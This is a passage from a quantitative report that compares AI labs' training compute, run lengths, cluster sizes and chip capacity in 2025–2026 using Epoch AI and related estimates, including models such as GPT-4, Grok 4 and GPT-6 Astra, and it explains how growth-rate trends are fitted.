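Working back along the trend from that crossing point gives a training time of about two months for a model released in early 2023 and about seven months for one released in September 2026. GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, which was long for that time. Astra's training time would be close to the trend if the unofficial dates for its pretraining, January to July 2026, are right. Reinforcement learning may have continued into August, which would bring the total to seven or eight months.

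However, the hardware evidence points to a shorter run. The 100,000 chips would have needed about 109 days in 16-bit, or 54 in 8-bit, to reach the compute figure from Our World in Data. If they had worked on Astra for six months, they would have averaged only 24% utilisation in 16-bit. The run may have started on fewer chips or included long interruptions, the compute estimate may be too low, or the unofficial dates may be wrong.

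No well-documented frontier run has lasted more than nine months, though Astra may have come close. This is weak evidence for the limit, because labs have other reasons to finish early. A press report from August 2026, quoted on *GPT 6*, describes AI as an industry that "measures technical leads in weeks". With the newer growth rates, and counting both better chips and better algorithms, a three-month run still gets about two-thirds as much effective compute as an 8.6-month run. A lab that would lose customers by waiting could easily accept that reduction.

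The length of a run may also become harder to define. If a lab keeps training one base model and releases several versions of it, as Vladimir_Nesov suspects OpenAI and Anthropic do, the base could train for well over nine months without any release appearing to break the limit. The economics would also differ, because the lab would earn money from earlier versions while training later ones and could change parts of its method along the way.

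### How large a cluster does a run need?

The age of the chips is one way to judge how quickly labs put new hardware to work. Another is to compare the largest training runs with the largest clusters that existed when they began. Pilz and colleagues did this by calculating how fast a cluster each run would have needed:

cluster speed needed = training compute ÷ (training time in seconds × 0.4)

The 0.4 is an assumed utilisation of 40%. When a developer had not published its training time, the time was estimated from the trend for the largest models. Each run was then dated to its publication date minus the length of training, which is closer to the day the cluster had to be ready. The results were compared only with company-owned clusters, since companies carry out nearly all large runs.

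For GPT-4, with 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 95 days of training, the formula gives 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is the peak 16-bit speed of about 21,000 A100s, reasonably close to the 25,000 in the leak. The estimated start date is less accurate. Counting back 95 days from the release puts it about seven months too late, because this ignores the time between the end of training and release.

Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company clusters consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. The speed needed grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, and the speed of the largest clusters grew by a factor of 3.0. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). If the two had really grown at the same rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time.

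That result does not rule out a real difference in growth rates. If runs had grown 3.4 times a year and clusters 3.0 times a year for six years, the cluster-to-run ratio would have halved, for example from 14 to 7. The data are too noisy to distinguish such a decline from a constant ratio of ten.

Several features of the method also push the ratio up or down:

| Source of error | Effect on the ratio |
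|---|---|
| Two months between the end of training and release | About 1.2 times too high |
| Seven months, as for GPT-4 | About 1.9 times too high |
| Cluster rated at its 8-bit speed, but the run used 16-bit numbers | Twice too high |
| Largest runs missing because developers did not disclose them | Too high |
| Largest clusters missing from the dataset | Too low |

Clusters triple in size each year, so a date two months too late matches the run with a cluster 1.2 times too large. The number format matters because Pilz and colleagues rated each cluster at the highest speed its chips reach in any format used for AI training. They couldn't use each run's actual format because the database of models doesn't record it. With a date two months too late and a 16-bit run on chips rated in 8-bit, a measured ratio of ten would correspond to a true ratio of about four.

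Clusters missing from the dataset could cancel some of this. The dataset contains only 10 to 20% of the world's AI cluster capacity, so a company could easily have had a larger cluster than any in the data. The true ratio was probably between 3 and 15 for most of the period. The evidence supports "several times" much better than "ten times".

### Delay or partial use

Delay is one simple explanation for why the largest clusters were so much faster than the largest runs required. If the speed of the largest clusters triples each year, it grows tenfold in about 2.1 years, so the largest run at any time needed a cluster about as fast as the record holder of two years earlier. Labs might be slow to get large clusters working properly or to learn how to train on them.

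The other explanation is that labs start using new clusters almost immediately, but a single training run uses only a tenth of the largest cluster or takes place on a smaller one elsewhere. The remaining chips would run experiments, train other models and serve users.

We can't tell from the growth rates which of these explanations is right. On a logarithmic chart, clusters and runs form two roughly parallel lines, and the lower line is both a factor of ten below the upper one and two years behind it. To distinguish the explanations, we need to know when the cluster used for a particular run opened and how much of the available hardware the run used.

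GPT-4's training began two years after the A100's launch, but OpenAI's cluster may have been only a few months old by then, so the gap may not mean that OpenAI was slow to use its new chips.

The timing is clearer for Astra. Based on Epoch AI's dates for the first two buildings at Abilene, the chips had been in place for between a few days and about four months when training probably began, far less than two years. The run also used nearly all the GPUs in those buildings, and possibly more.

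Even so, the run was far smaller than the largest OpenAI could in principle have attempted. The two buildings held the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, or roughly 14% of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. The rest of its chips were at other sites and used for other work.

About a year earlier, according to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of them for three months. Josh You said this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed the chips for its users and experiments. Astra's estimated compute is only slightly below 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI could spare the chips for a run of that size once its fleet had grown enough that the run used about a seventh of it.

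This suggests that part of the delay comes from labs' reluctance to commit all their chips to one run. A lab may have enough chips for a very large run long before it makes sense to use them all for it, so it waits until the run would take a tolerable share of the fleet. To outsiders, this looks like a slow start on new hardware.

GPT-5 is even harder to explain by delay alone. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even as its spending on research compute rose. If the only factor were a two-year delay between getting hardware and using it in final runs, those runs should keep growing as the clusters had. OpenAI had the hardware for a larger final run but chose to use it differently. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

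The hardware used for a final training run can also do a lot of other work. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest data centre in December 2025 had the capacity for more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. This figure describes what the site could do, not what anyone ran there, but Lee points out that larger sites let labs increase both the scale and the number of their experiments.

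### Clusters and runs in 2025 and 2026

The figures from Pilz and colleagues end in early 2025, and Epoch AI has since replaced their dataset with its records of data centres. The table below applies the same method to three later models using these newer records. Because there are no confirmed training durations, each model is assumed to have trained for 100 days at 40% utilisation and finished on the day of its release.

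| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Assumed start | Speed needed, FLOP/s | Largest data centre at that date | Its capacity, H100-equivalents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | November 2024 | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 11 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | March 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | May 2026 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 | 5.0 |

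GPT-4.5 is close to the old factor of ten, but the two larger runs are well below it. For these models, labs seem to be using a larger share of the computing power available at the biggest sites. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the ratios depend heavily on the assumed durations. If Grok 4 had trained for 200 days on Colossus 1, it would have needed half the computing speed, and the ratio would be 5.5 as long as the site stayed the same size.

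Astra's ratio also depends on when training began and how long it lasted. In January 2026 the largest data centre was New Carlisle, with 470,000 H100-equivalents, which gives a ratio of 3.4 for a 100-day run and 6.2 for a 180-day run. If OpenAI trained in 8-bit and finished in 54 days, the ratio is 1.8.

Comparing the hardware directly avoids the guesses about duration and utilisation. The 100,000 Blackwell chips known to have been used for Astra had about half the capacity of New Carlisle at the start of the year. A data centre first passed Astra's 250,000 H100-equivalents between February and June 2025, when the record for a single site rose from 200,000 to 300,000. Measured this way, the delay is seven to eleven months instead of two years. Little of it was time that OpenAI's own chips sat unused, because part of the gap between the largest run and the largest site is a difference between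 companies. New Carlisle belongs to Amazon, which built it for Anthropic.

The ratio can be much larger within one company, as Anthropic's models show. According to Sam McCandlish's statement, most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, though the largest may have taken much more. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a capacity of 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for 100 days, about one forty-seventh of New Carlisle's capacity in March 2026. A two-year delay can't explain the whole gap for the typical Claude model, because clusters growing 3 times a year become only nine times as fast in that time, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. Evidently, a lab with such a site uses most of it for things other than one final run at a time.

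The newer data have their own limitation, because the largest data centre isn't necessarily the largest training cluster. Epoch AI notes that an owner may divide a site between several jobs even if all its servers are on one network. The table's ratios are then too high, because they compare a run with capacity that no single job could have used.

A lab can also link several campuses for one run. Epoch AI says this is uncommon so far and has been demonstrated only below frontier scale. That is hard to reconcile with reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites, unless the sites were close together or the frontier has since moved past those runs. Astra doesn't appear to have been trained this way. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI said the run took place at its Stargate site in Texas, and doesn't mention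 a second location.

If training across campuses becomes normal, the largest single site will be the wrong basis for comparing labs. Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin had 450,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, and the one in Atlanta was due to reach 740,000 in June. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user of both. Together the two sites would have about 1.2 million, slightly more than the 1.1 million that Epoch AI projected for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in July. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November.

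Linking campuses may soon become more attractive, because the growth of single sites is about to pause. The record for a single site has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since August 2024, but Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the computing speed needed for the largest runs keeps growing by a factor of 3.4 a year from Astra's level, a run starting in May 2027 would need about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Colossus 2 could supply only about 2.4 times that speed in 8-bit, and would have little margin in 16-bit.

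A lab at that point would have to give most of a record-sized site to one run, join several sites together, or train for longer and run into the nine-month limit. It could also wait for a large enough site to open, since Epoch AI projects 3.5 million H100-equivalents at a site in Cedar Rapids by November 2027. The wait-or-train model would then apply more to buildings than to chips, because the chips the lab wanted might already be on sale.

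## Comparing labs with one another at a given date

Two labs seldom release models on the same day, so a comparison of their training compute also picks up the time between the releases. If the compute used for new models grows by a factor of G a year, a model released d months after another should have more compute by:

date-mismatch factor = G^(d/12)

Our World in Data reports that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.3 a year since 2010. Epoch AI reports a factor of about 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

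| Months between releases | Factor at 4.3 a year | Factor at 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 24 | 18 | 25 |

If training compute across the field doubles every six months, a lab that uses twice as much compute as a rival used six months earlier has only kept up with the field. Dividing the ratio of the later model's compute to the earlier model's by the field's growth between the two dates shows which model used more compute for its time.

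### Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after training it with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI released Astra 14 months later, with an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶. Astra used 1.9 times as much compute, but 14 months of growth at 4.3 a year would have given 5.5 times as much, or 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Relative to the trend, Astra is about a third as large as Grok 4. A lab starting from Grok 4 and growing at the trend rate would have reached Astra's compute in about five months.

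One reason is that Grok 4 was unusually large. It came out a little over four months after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and used about eight times as much compute, compared with the 1.7 times expected from the trend. Astra is ahead of the trend when measured from GPT-4.5 instead of Grok 4, with 15 times the compute after 18 months against an expected 8.9 times. Whether Astra is ahead of or behind the trend can therefore depend on the starting model.

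The Grok 4 estimate may be a little high. Epoch AI calculates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, using known details of Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from it. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, those hours allow at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies 57% utilisation. The usual 30 to 50% would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, unless xAI did part of the training in 8-bit. If Grok 4 used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Astra used 2.7 times as much, which is still only half of what the trend would give.

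Astra would match or exceed Grok 4 relative to the trend only if Grok 4's true training compute were 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP or less, which implies utilisation below 20%, or if Astra's were at least 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The second case is harder to rule out, because 100,000 Blackwell chips could reach that total in about 160 days of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, and the unofficial dates for Astra's pretraining allow for a run of that length.

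The table below gives rough probabilities for both rankings, on the same assumptions about errors as the earlier table of Epoch AI's confidence bands.

| Band for both estimates | Chance that Astra used more compute | Chance that Astra is lower relative to the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (within 3 times) | 75% | 87% |
| Likely (within 10 times) | 63% | 71% |
| Speculative (within 31 times) | 58% | 64% |

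The middle row is probably the fairest, since both estimates depend partly on vague company statements. The ranking against the trend is safer than the other ranking because its gap is larger, a factor of 2.9 instead of 1.9. It also depends little on the exact growth rate, since Astra falls short of Grok 4's pace at any rate above 1.7x a year.

Changing the date has a large effect on the size of the shortfall:

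| Date used | Grok 4 | Astra | Gap in months | Expected growth | Actual growth ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 | 5.5 | 0.34 |
| Training start, if Grok 4 trained for 100 days | March 2025 | January 2026 | 10 | 3.4 | 0.56 |
| Training start, if Grok 4's run began when Colossus opened | September 2024 | January 2026 | 16 | 7.0 | 0.27 |
| Cluster operational at the size of the run | February 2025 | December 2025 | 10 | 3.4 | 0.56 |
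| Hardware availability | December 2022 | March 2025 | 27 | 27 | 0.07 |

Astra is below Grok 4's pace in every row. The last row is the least fair, because it treats xAI, which was founded in 2023, as if it could have started in 2022, when the first buyers received H100s. Default offsets wouldn't help either, because they move both models' dates by the same amount and leave the gap at 14 months.

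Only an extreme combination of dates reverses the result. Suppose xAI trained Grok 4 on all 200,000 chips for the 51 days before its release, and OpenAI started Astra in late September 2025, as soon as the first building at Abilene was full. The runs would then have started about four months apart, and Astra would be slightly ahead of Grok 4's pace.

Another approach, which doesn't require a growth rate, is to compare the training compute of each lab's largest released model on the same day. On 1 August 2025, xAI's largest model had used about eight times as much compute as OpenAI's. On 1 October 2026, the largest known OpenAI run had used nearly twice as much as Grok 4. These snapshots are easy to interpret, but they change abruptly with each release and leave out models that a lab has finished but not released.

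### Capacity on the same day

Capacity is easier to compare at a fixed date because every lab has some capacity on any given day. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates in H100-equivalents, using its current 8-bit rule.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 4.5 times | Its own figures for electrical power |
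| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 3.8 times | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 5.7 times | OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 4.0 times | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3.0 times | Company filings and records of its sites |

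The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's announcement of the data. The documentation lists 635,000 for SpaceXAI, but the difference is too small to affect the ranking.

OpenAI's estimated lead over DeepMind is uncertain. If the errors in the estimates are independent and roughly log-normal, there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more capacity. The same calculation gives about a 92% chance that OpenAI had more than Anthropic, and a 68% chance that Anthropic had more than Meta's lab.

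For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025 and works out which chips that power could run. OpenAI rents on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. After small corrections, the central estimate of power is 1,950 megawatts. The mix matters a lot because that much power could run either 1.34 million H100s or enough GB200s to equal 2.36 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate is equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, which lies between the two because OpenAI's fleet includes both generations.

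The power-based estimates can be checked against spending. Epoch AI also converted OpenAI's reported cloud bills into capacity and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the power-based figure. For the end of 2024, it got 506,000 from spending and 386,000 from power. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew by a factor of 4.5 during 2025 according to the power-based estimates, but only 3.2 according to the spending-based ones.

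Anthropic's 2024 figure comes from spending alone, while OpenAI's does not. In the table, Anthropic had 54% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024, but it had only 41% if both figures are based on spending. Some of the change between the two years could therefore come from a change of method.

### Owners, users and cloud customers

If the table counted chips by owner, OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost none. Epoch AI notes that xAI, before SpaceX bought the company, was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of its compute. Google would be far ahead, with an estimated 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including 3.73 million in its own TPUs. Meta owned about 2.31 million.

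Getting from Google's chips to DeepMind's takes several steps. Not all the chips Google had bought were running yet, and Epoch AI puts the operational share at 69%, which leaves 3.42 million. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI then estimates that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half, mostly to run Gemini for businesses, and 57% of the other half:

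0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

That gives DeepMind 46% of 3.42 million, or about 1.58 million. The two percentages are largely guesswork, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

The operational share corrects for another date mismatch. Epoch AI measures OpenAI's fleet by the power it was using but Google's by chip purchases, and chips typically go into use between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold. Ignoring a lag of about three months would raise DeepMind's total to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, which would put it well ahead of OpenAI and change which lab comes first.

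The calculation for Meta is similar. About 74% of its chips were operational, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. Meta uses most of the rest to choose posts and advertisements for users of its social networks. Epoch AI also adds about 91,000 H100-equivalents for rented capacity, although there is a fair chance that Meta had none of it in use by the end of the year.

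Cloud companies complicate the comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic because they run both labs' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips used for this, so Epoch AI counts them, at roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, so Epoch AI excludes them, though they could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

| Chips running models for cloud companies' customers | Anthropic's capacity as a share of OpenAI's, end of 2025 |
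|---|---|
| Included for Anthropic only, as in the estimates | 68% |
| Excluded for both | 61% |
| Included for both, using the high estimate for Microsoft | 55% |

Excluding these chips is better for judging how much research a lab could do, because the lab may be unable to move them to other work. Including them better shows how much compute the world uses for each lab's models.

The five labs together used AI chips equivalent to 6.1 million H100s, or 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operational worldwide at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then.

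### Training, experiments and users

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development, or about 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, so its research fleet was probably at least 600,000 H100-equivalents. The two labs may therefore have been closer in research capacity than in total capacity.

DeepMind may have had more research compute than either. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that about 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind training, which would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half its compute went to the cloud business, because the two shares together would leave little for running Gemini in consumer products and for Google's other work.

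Alphabet's accounts offer weaker support. In 2025 the company spent $16.8 billion in a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google pays much less for each unit of compute, since it makes its own chips and doesn't have to cover a cloud company's profit margin. But the category also includes legal and charitable spending, and Alphabet doesn't say how much of the total went to compute.

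Labs also differ in how much of their capacity they put into one run. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, about 13% of its AI division's estimated capacity at the end of 2024. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips were about 14% of OpenAI's capacity a year later. If Grok 4 trained for 100 days, it used about 102,500 H100s, or about 44% of the roughly 235,000 H100-equivalents xAI had at the time, counting Colossus and some rented chips. If it trained for 51 days, it used all 200,000 Colossus chips, or 85% of xAI's capacity.

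xAI could therefore train the largest known model of mid-2025 with a much smaller fleet than OpenAI's. A comparison with Anthropic shows the same thing. At the end of 2024 the two companies had almost equal capacity, a little over 200,000 H100-equivalents each. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out less than two months later with more than three times as much. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had about twice xAI's capacity.

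### Newer figures for 2026

Epoch AI has no full set of estimates for 2026, so the newest evidence comes in different units and from different months.

| Company | Newest evidence | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Planned compute spending of $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure | Whole of 2026 | Epoch AI, from Greg Brockman's testimony |
| Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter | Third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
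| Google | TPU shipments equal to 2 million H100s in one quarter | Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Meta | 996,000 H100-equivalents for its AI lab | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| SpaceXAI | About 1.1 million H100-equivalents, excluding rented chips | Mid-2026 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei | One data centre with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity | November 2026 | Epoch AI |

The estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI is six months older than SpaceXAI's 1.1 million, so comparing them directly would make SpaceXAI's capacity look too high relative to OpenAI's, at 63%. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple during 2026. If it tripled at a steady rate, OpenAI had about 3 million H100-equivalents by mid-year, and SpaceXAI had about 36% of that, almost the same share as in December.

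SpaceXAI's total also depends on how much computing capacity its parent, SpaceX, rents to other companies. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, but Anthropic had rented all of the first site (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of the second. Google agreed to rent 110,000 more GPUs starting in October, probably equal to 280,000 H100s. Counting these chips for both SpaceX and its customers would inflate the industry total.

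Anthropic gained at least 480,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, from Colossus 1 and the expansion of its main Amazon campus in Indiana. That puts its capacity at roughly 1.7 million or more by mid-year, compared with about 3 million for OpenAI. Its spending was also growing faster, at 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter was about 80% of OpenAI's average planned quarter, although OpenAI was probably spending more than its average by then.

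Spending in 2026 may be a poor guide to capacity. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour if the chips are the Blackwells Epoch AI expects. Epoch AI assumes an hourly rate of about $1.34 for the contracts Meta signed in 2025. A lab that rented early could have three times as much compute as one that rented late and spends the same.

Google's quarterly TPU shipments exceed DeepMind's entire estimated capacity at the end of 2025, but much of the new hardware will go to other users. Google expects just over half of its machine-learning compute to serve its cloud business in 2026, and that business's customers include Anthropic. Meta's lab should also have grown, since its reported rental deals total $7–8 billion a year. At the price Epoch AI assumes, that would rent around 640,000 H100-equivalents once all the capacity is running.

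Chinese labs are much harder to compare. Epoch AI's estimates of lab capacity so far cover only American developers. Huawei develops AI models as well as chips, and if Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, would have about 77,000. But this is only one site, and Huawei may rent much of its capacity to others.

National figures give a sense of the limits on labs' compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Ten per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 would be 1.6 million, slightly less than OpenAI's compute alone. This estimate is rough because the share is from November 2026, almost a year after the total.

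Training compute gives a similar result for one Chinese company. Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance's 2024 model Doubao-pro used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, about one thirty-eighth of Astra's total. Two years of growth at the trend rate account for a factor of 18, which leaves a gap of about a factor of 2. ByteDance may have trained much larger models since.

### Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips

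H100-equivalents put different chips on one scale, but the chips vary in power use, price and how much of their peak speed a lab can get. Epoch AI's estimates imply:

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Power per chip, including its share of the server | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 watts | 688 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 watts | 754 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 watts | 1,211 |
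| Google's TPUs, average of recent generations | Varies | Varies | 1,009 |

Trainium2 is slower than an H100 but gives slightly more peak speed for the same electricity, and it is far behind the GB200 on both measures. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 used about half of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025. If that share were 80% rather than 20%, the estimate of Anthropic's capacity would be 15% lower, at 1.11 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.3 million. Comparing the labs by power alone would therefore overstate Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic has 74% of OpenAI's gigawatts but 68% of its H100-equivalents.

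Google's newest TPU, the TPUv7, is close to the GB200 in peak speed, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it costs 44% less per hour to own and operate. Google can therefore get far more capacity than OpenAI for the same money, even before counting the profit margin OpenAI pays its cloud suppliers.

Comparing chips by peak speed favours those with low utilisation. If two chips have the same peak but one runs at 40% utilisation and the other at 25%, the first does 1.6 times as much training. Utilisation depends partly on software. Google has years of experience training its largest models on TPUs, but developers wrote most other training software for Nvidia chips first, so a lab that moves to Huawei's Ascend may have lower utilisation until its engineers adapt their code.

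Huawei's totals are also hard to match to a date. Epoch AI bases its TPU and Nvidia counts on the makers' revenue, but it uses outside estimates for Huawei, and it isn't clear whether those cover chips sold or chips in use.

Peak speed is an even worse measure for running finished models. Epoch AI built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while peak 8-bit speed grew by a factor of only 2.6. A lab with new chips may therefore have a larger lead over one with old chips in serving users than in H100-equivalents. The index doesn't measure how much faster the new chips are for training.

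### Which labs outsiders can see

Another problem with comparing labs using lists of known clusters is that only some companies publicise theirs. Pilz and colleagues found that their 2025 dataset covered 43% of Meta's reported chips, about 5% of Google's H100s and none of Apple's. Its coverage of TPUs was also limited, since Google rarely announces where it installs them. The dataset covered about 15% of the largest companies' combined chip stocks.

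If Meta and Google had each owned 500,000 H100s, and the dataset covered 43% of Meta's and 5% of Google's, it would show 215,000 for Meta and 25,000 for Google, making Meta look almost nine times as large. Dividing by the coverage rates can't solve this problem, because calculating those rates requires the companies' real totals. The dataset is therefore useful for showing how large known clusters have become, but not for ranking the companies that own them.

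Estimates of whole fleets avoid this problem, but they are also more precise for some labs than for others. The upper end of the 90% interval is 1.3 times the lower end for SpaceXAI, 1.7 times for OpenAI and 2.7 times for Meta's lab. As a listed company, SpaceX has disclosed a lot about its two main sites. Meta is listed too, but it doesn't report how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its social networks, so even an exact count of the chips it owns would leave most of the uncertainty.

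## Measuring growth in training compute over the years

Comparing models released months apart requires knowing how fast training compute grows across the field. The most quoted estimates are that it has grown by a factor of about 4.3 per year for notable models since 2010 and about 5 per year for frontier language models since 2020. Both rates are slopes of straight lines fitted to compute estimates for individual models, so they depend on which models the analyst includes and what date the analyst assigns to each.

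### Fitting the line

A quantity that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The analyst therefore takes the logarithm of each model's training compute and finds the line that comes closest to all the points:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × date

growth per year = 10^b

The growth rate between two models can be calculated by hand. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in May 2020, with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-4, released 2.8 years later, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a 68-fold increase, or 1.83 factors of ten. Dividing 1.83 by 2.8 years gives a slope of 0.65 factors of ten a year, which means compute grew about 4.5-fold each year (10^0.65 ≈ 4.5).

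Epoch AI fits a trend line to 428 notable models. Release date explains 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, and the rest comes from differences between models of the same age. For example, PeptideBERT, a small biology model, and Falcon-180B, a large language model, came out nine days apart in 2023, but Falcon-180B used 78 million times as much compute. With so many models, the fit estimates the average growth rate fairly precisely, but it is of little use for predicting any one model's compute.

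Estimates of the growth rate for notable models have changed little as the data have grown. Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year in 2022, using 98 models, and 4.1 in 2024, using 333. Its page on the 428 models, which run to September 2025, gives 4.4 in the headline and 4.7 in the results table (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), presumably because Epoch AI updated only one of them. Our World in Data gave 4.3 in December 2026. These differences are about the size of the statistical error, but they compound. After 15 years, growth of 4.7 times a year gives 2.7 times as much compute as growth of 4.4.

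### Which models count

The choice of models changes the estimated growth rate much more than the later revisions did. Epoch AI published all of the following rates in the same 2024 analysis, using the same database.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
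| Ten largest at the time of release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Large models, by Epoch AI's older definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7 | 3.4 to 4.0 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The older definition covered models whose compute was well above the average for a two-year window, and it gives 3.7, compared with 5.3 for the newer one. The choice of cutoff hardly affects the newer figure, since any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20 models gives between 5.1 and 5.4.

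The growth factor of 9.5 a year for language models reflects their catching up with other AI systems. Developers trained early language models with far less compute than the largest game-playing and vision systems, then scaled them up quickly until GPT-3 reached the overall frontier in 2020. Growth then slowed to a factor of about 5 a year, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have badly overestimated the training compute of later models.

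A few unusual models can also change the measured growth rate. Epoch AI calculated the rate of 4.2 for the largest models since 2018 without two versions of DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because most of their compute went into simulating games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3. Epoch AI seems to have changed its estimates for these two models since then, possibly because it stopped counting the simulated games. In the list with 428 models, AlphaGo Zero has 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a tenth of the figure for Google's translation system of the year before, so it would no longer stand out.

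Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives a growth rate of a factor of 5 per year since 2020 for the training compute of frontier language models. The estimate is now based on the five largest models at each date.

### What a changing lag does to the slope

All these fits use release dates. A chart of the clusters that trained the same models would use earlier dates, and it could have a different slope from the fits even if every compute figure is correct.

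If every model comes out exactly two years after its developer acquires the hardware, plotting compute by release date instead of acquisition date moves the trend line two years to the right without changing its slope. At any given date the release line is lower, by a factor of 9 if compute triples every year, but an analyst who only wants the growth rate can ignore the lag.

A lag that gets longer or shorter does change the slope. Let g be the growth rate by acquisition date, expressed as a natural logarithm, and let L′ be the change in the lag, in years per year of acquisitions. Each year of acquisitions then takes up 1 + L′ years of releases, so:

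growth rate by release date = g ÷ (1 + L′)

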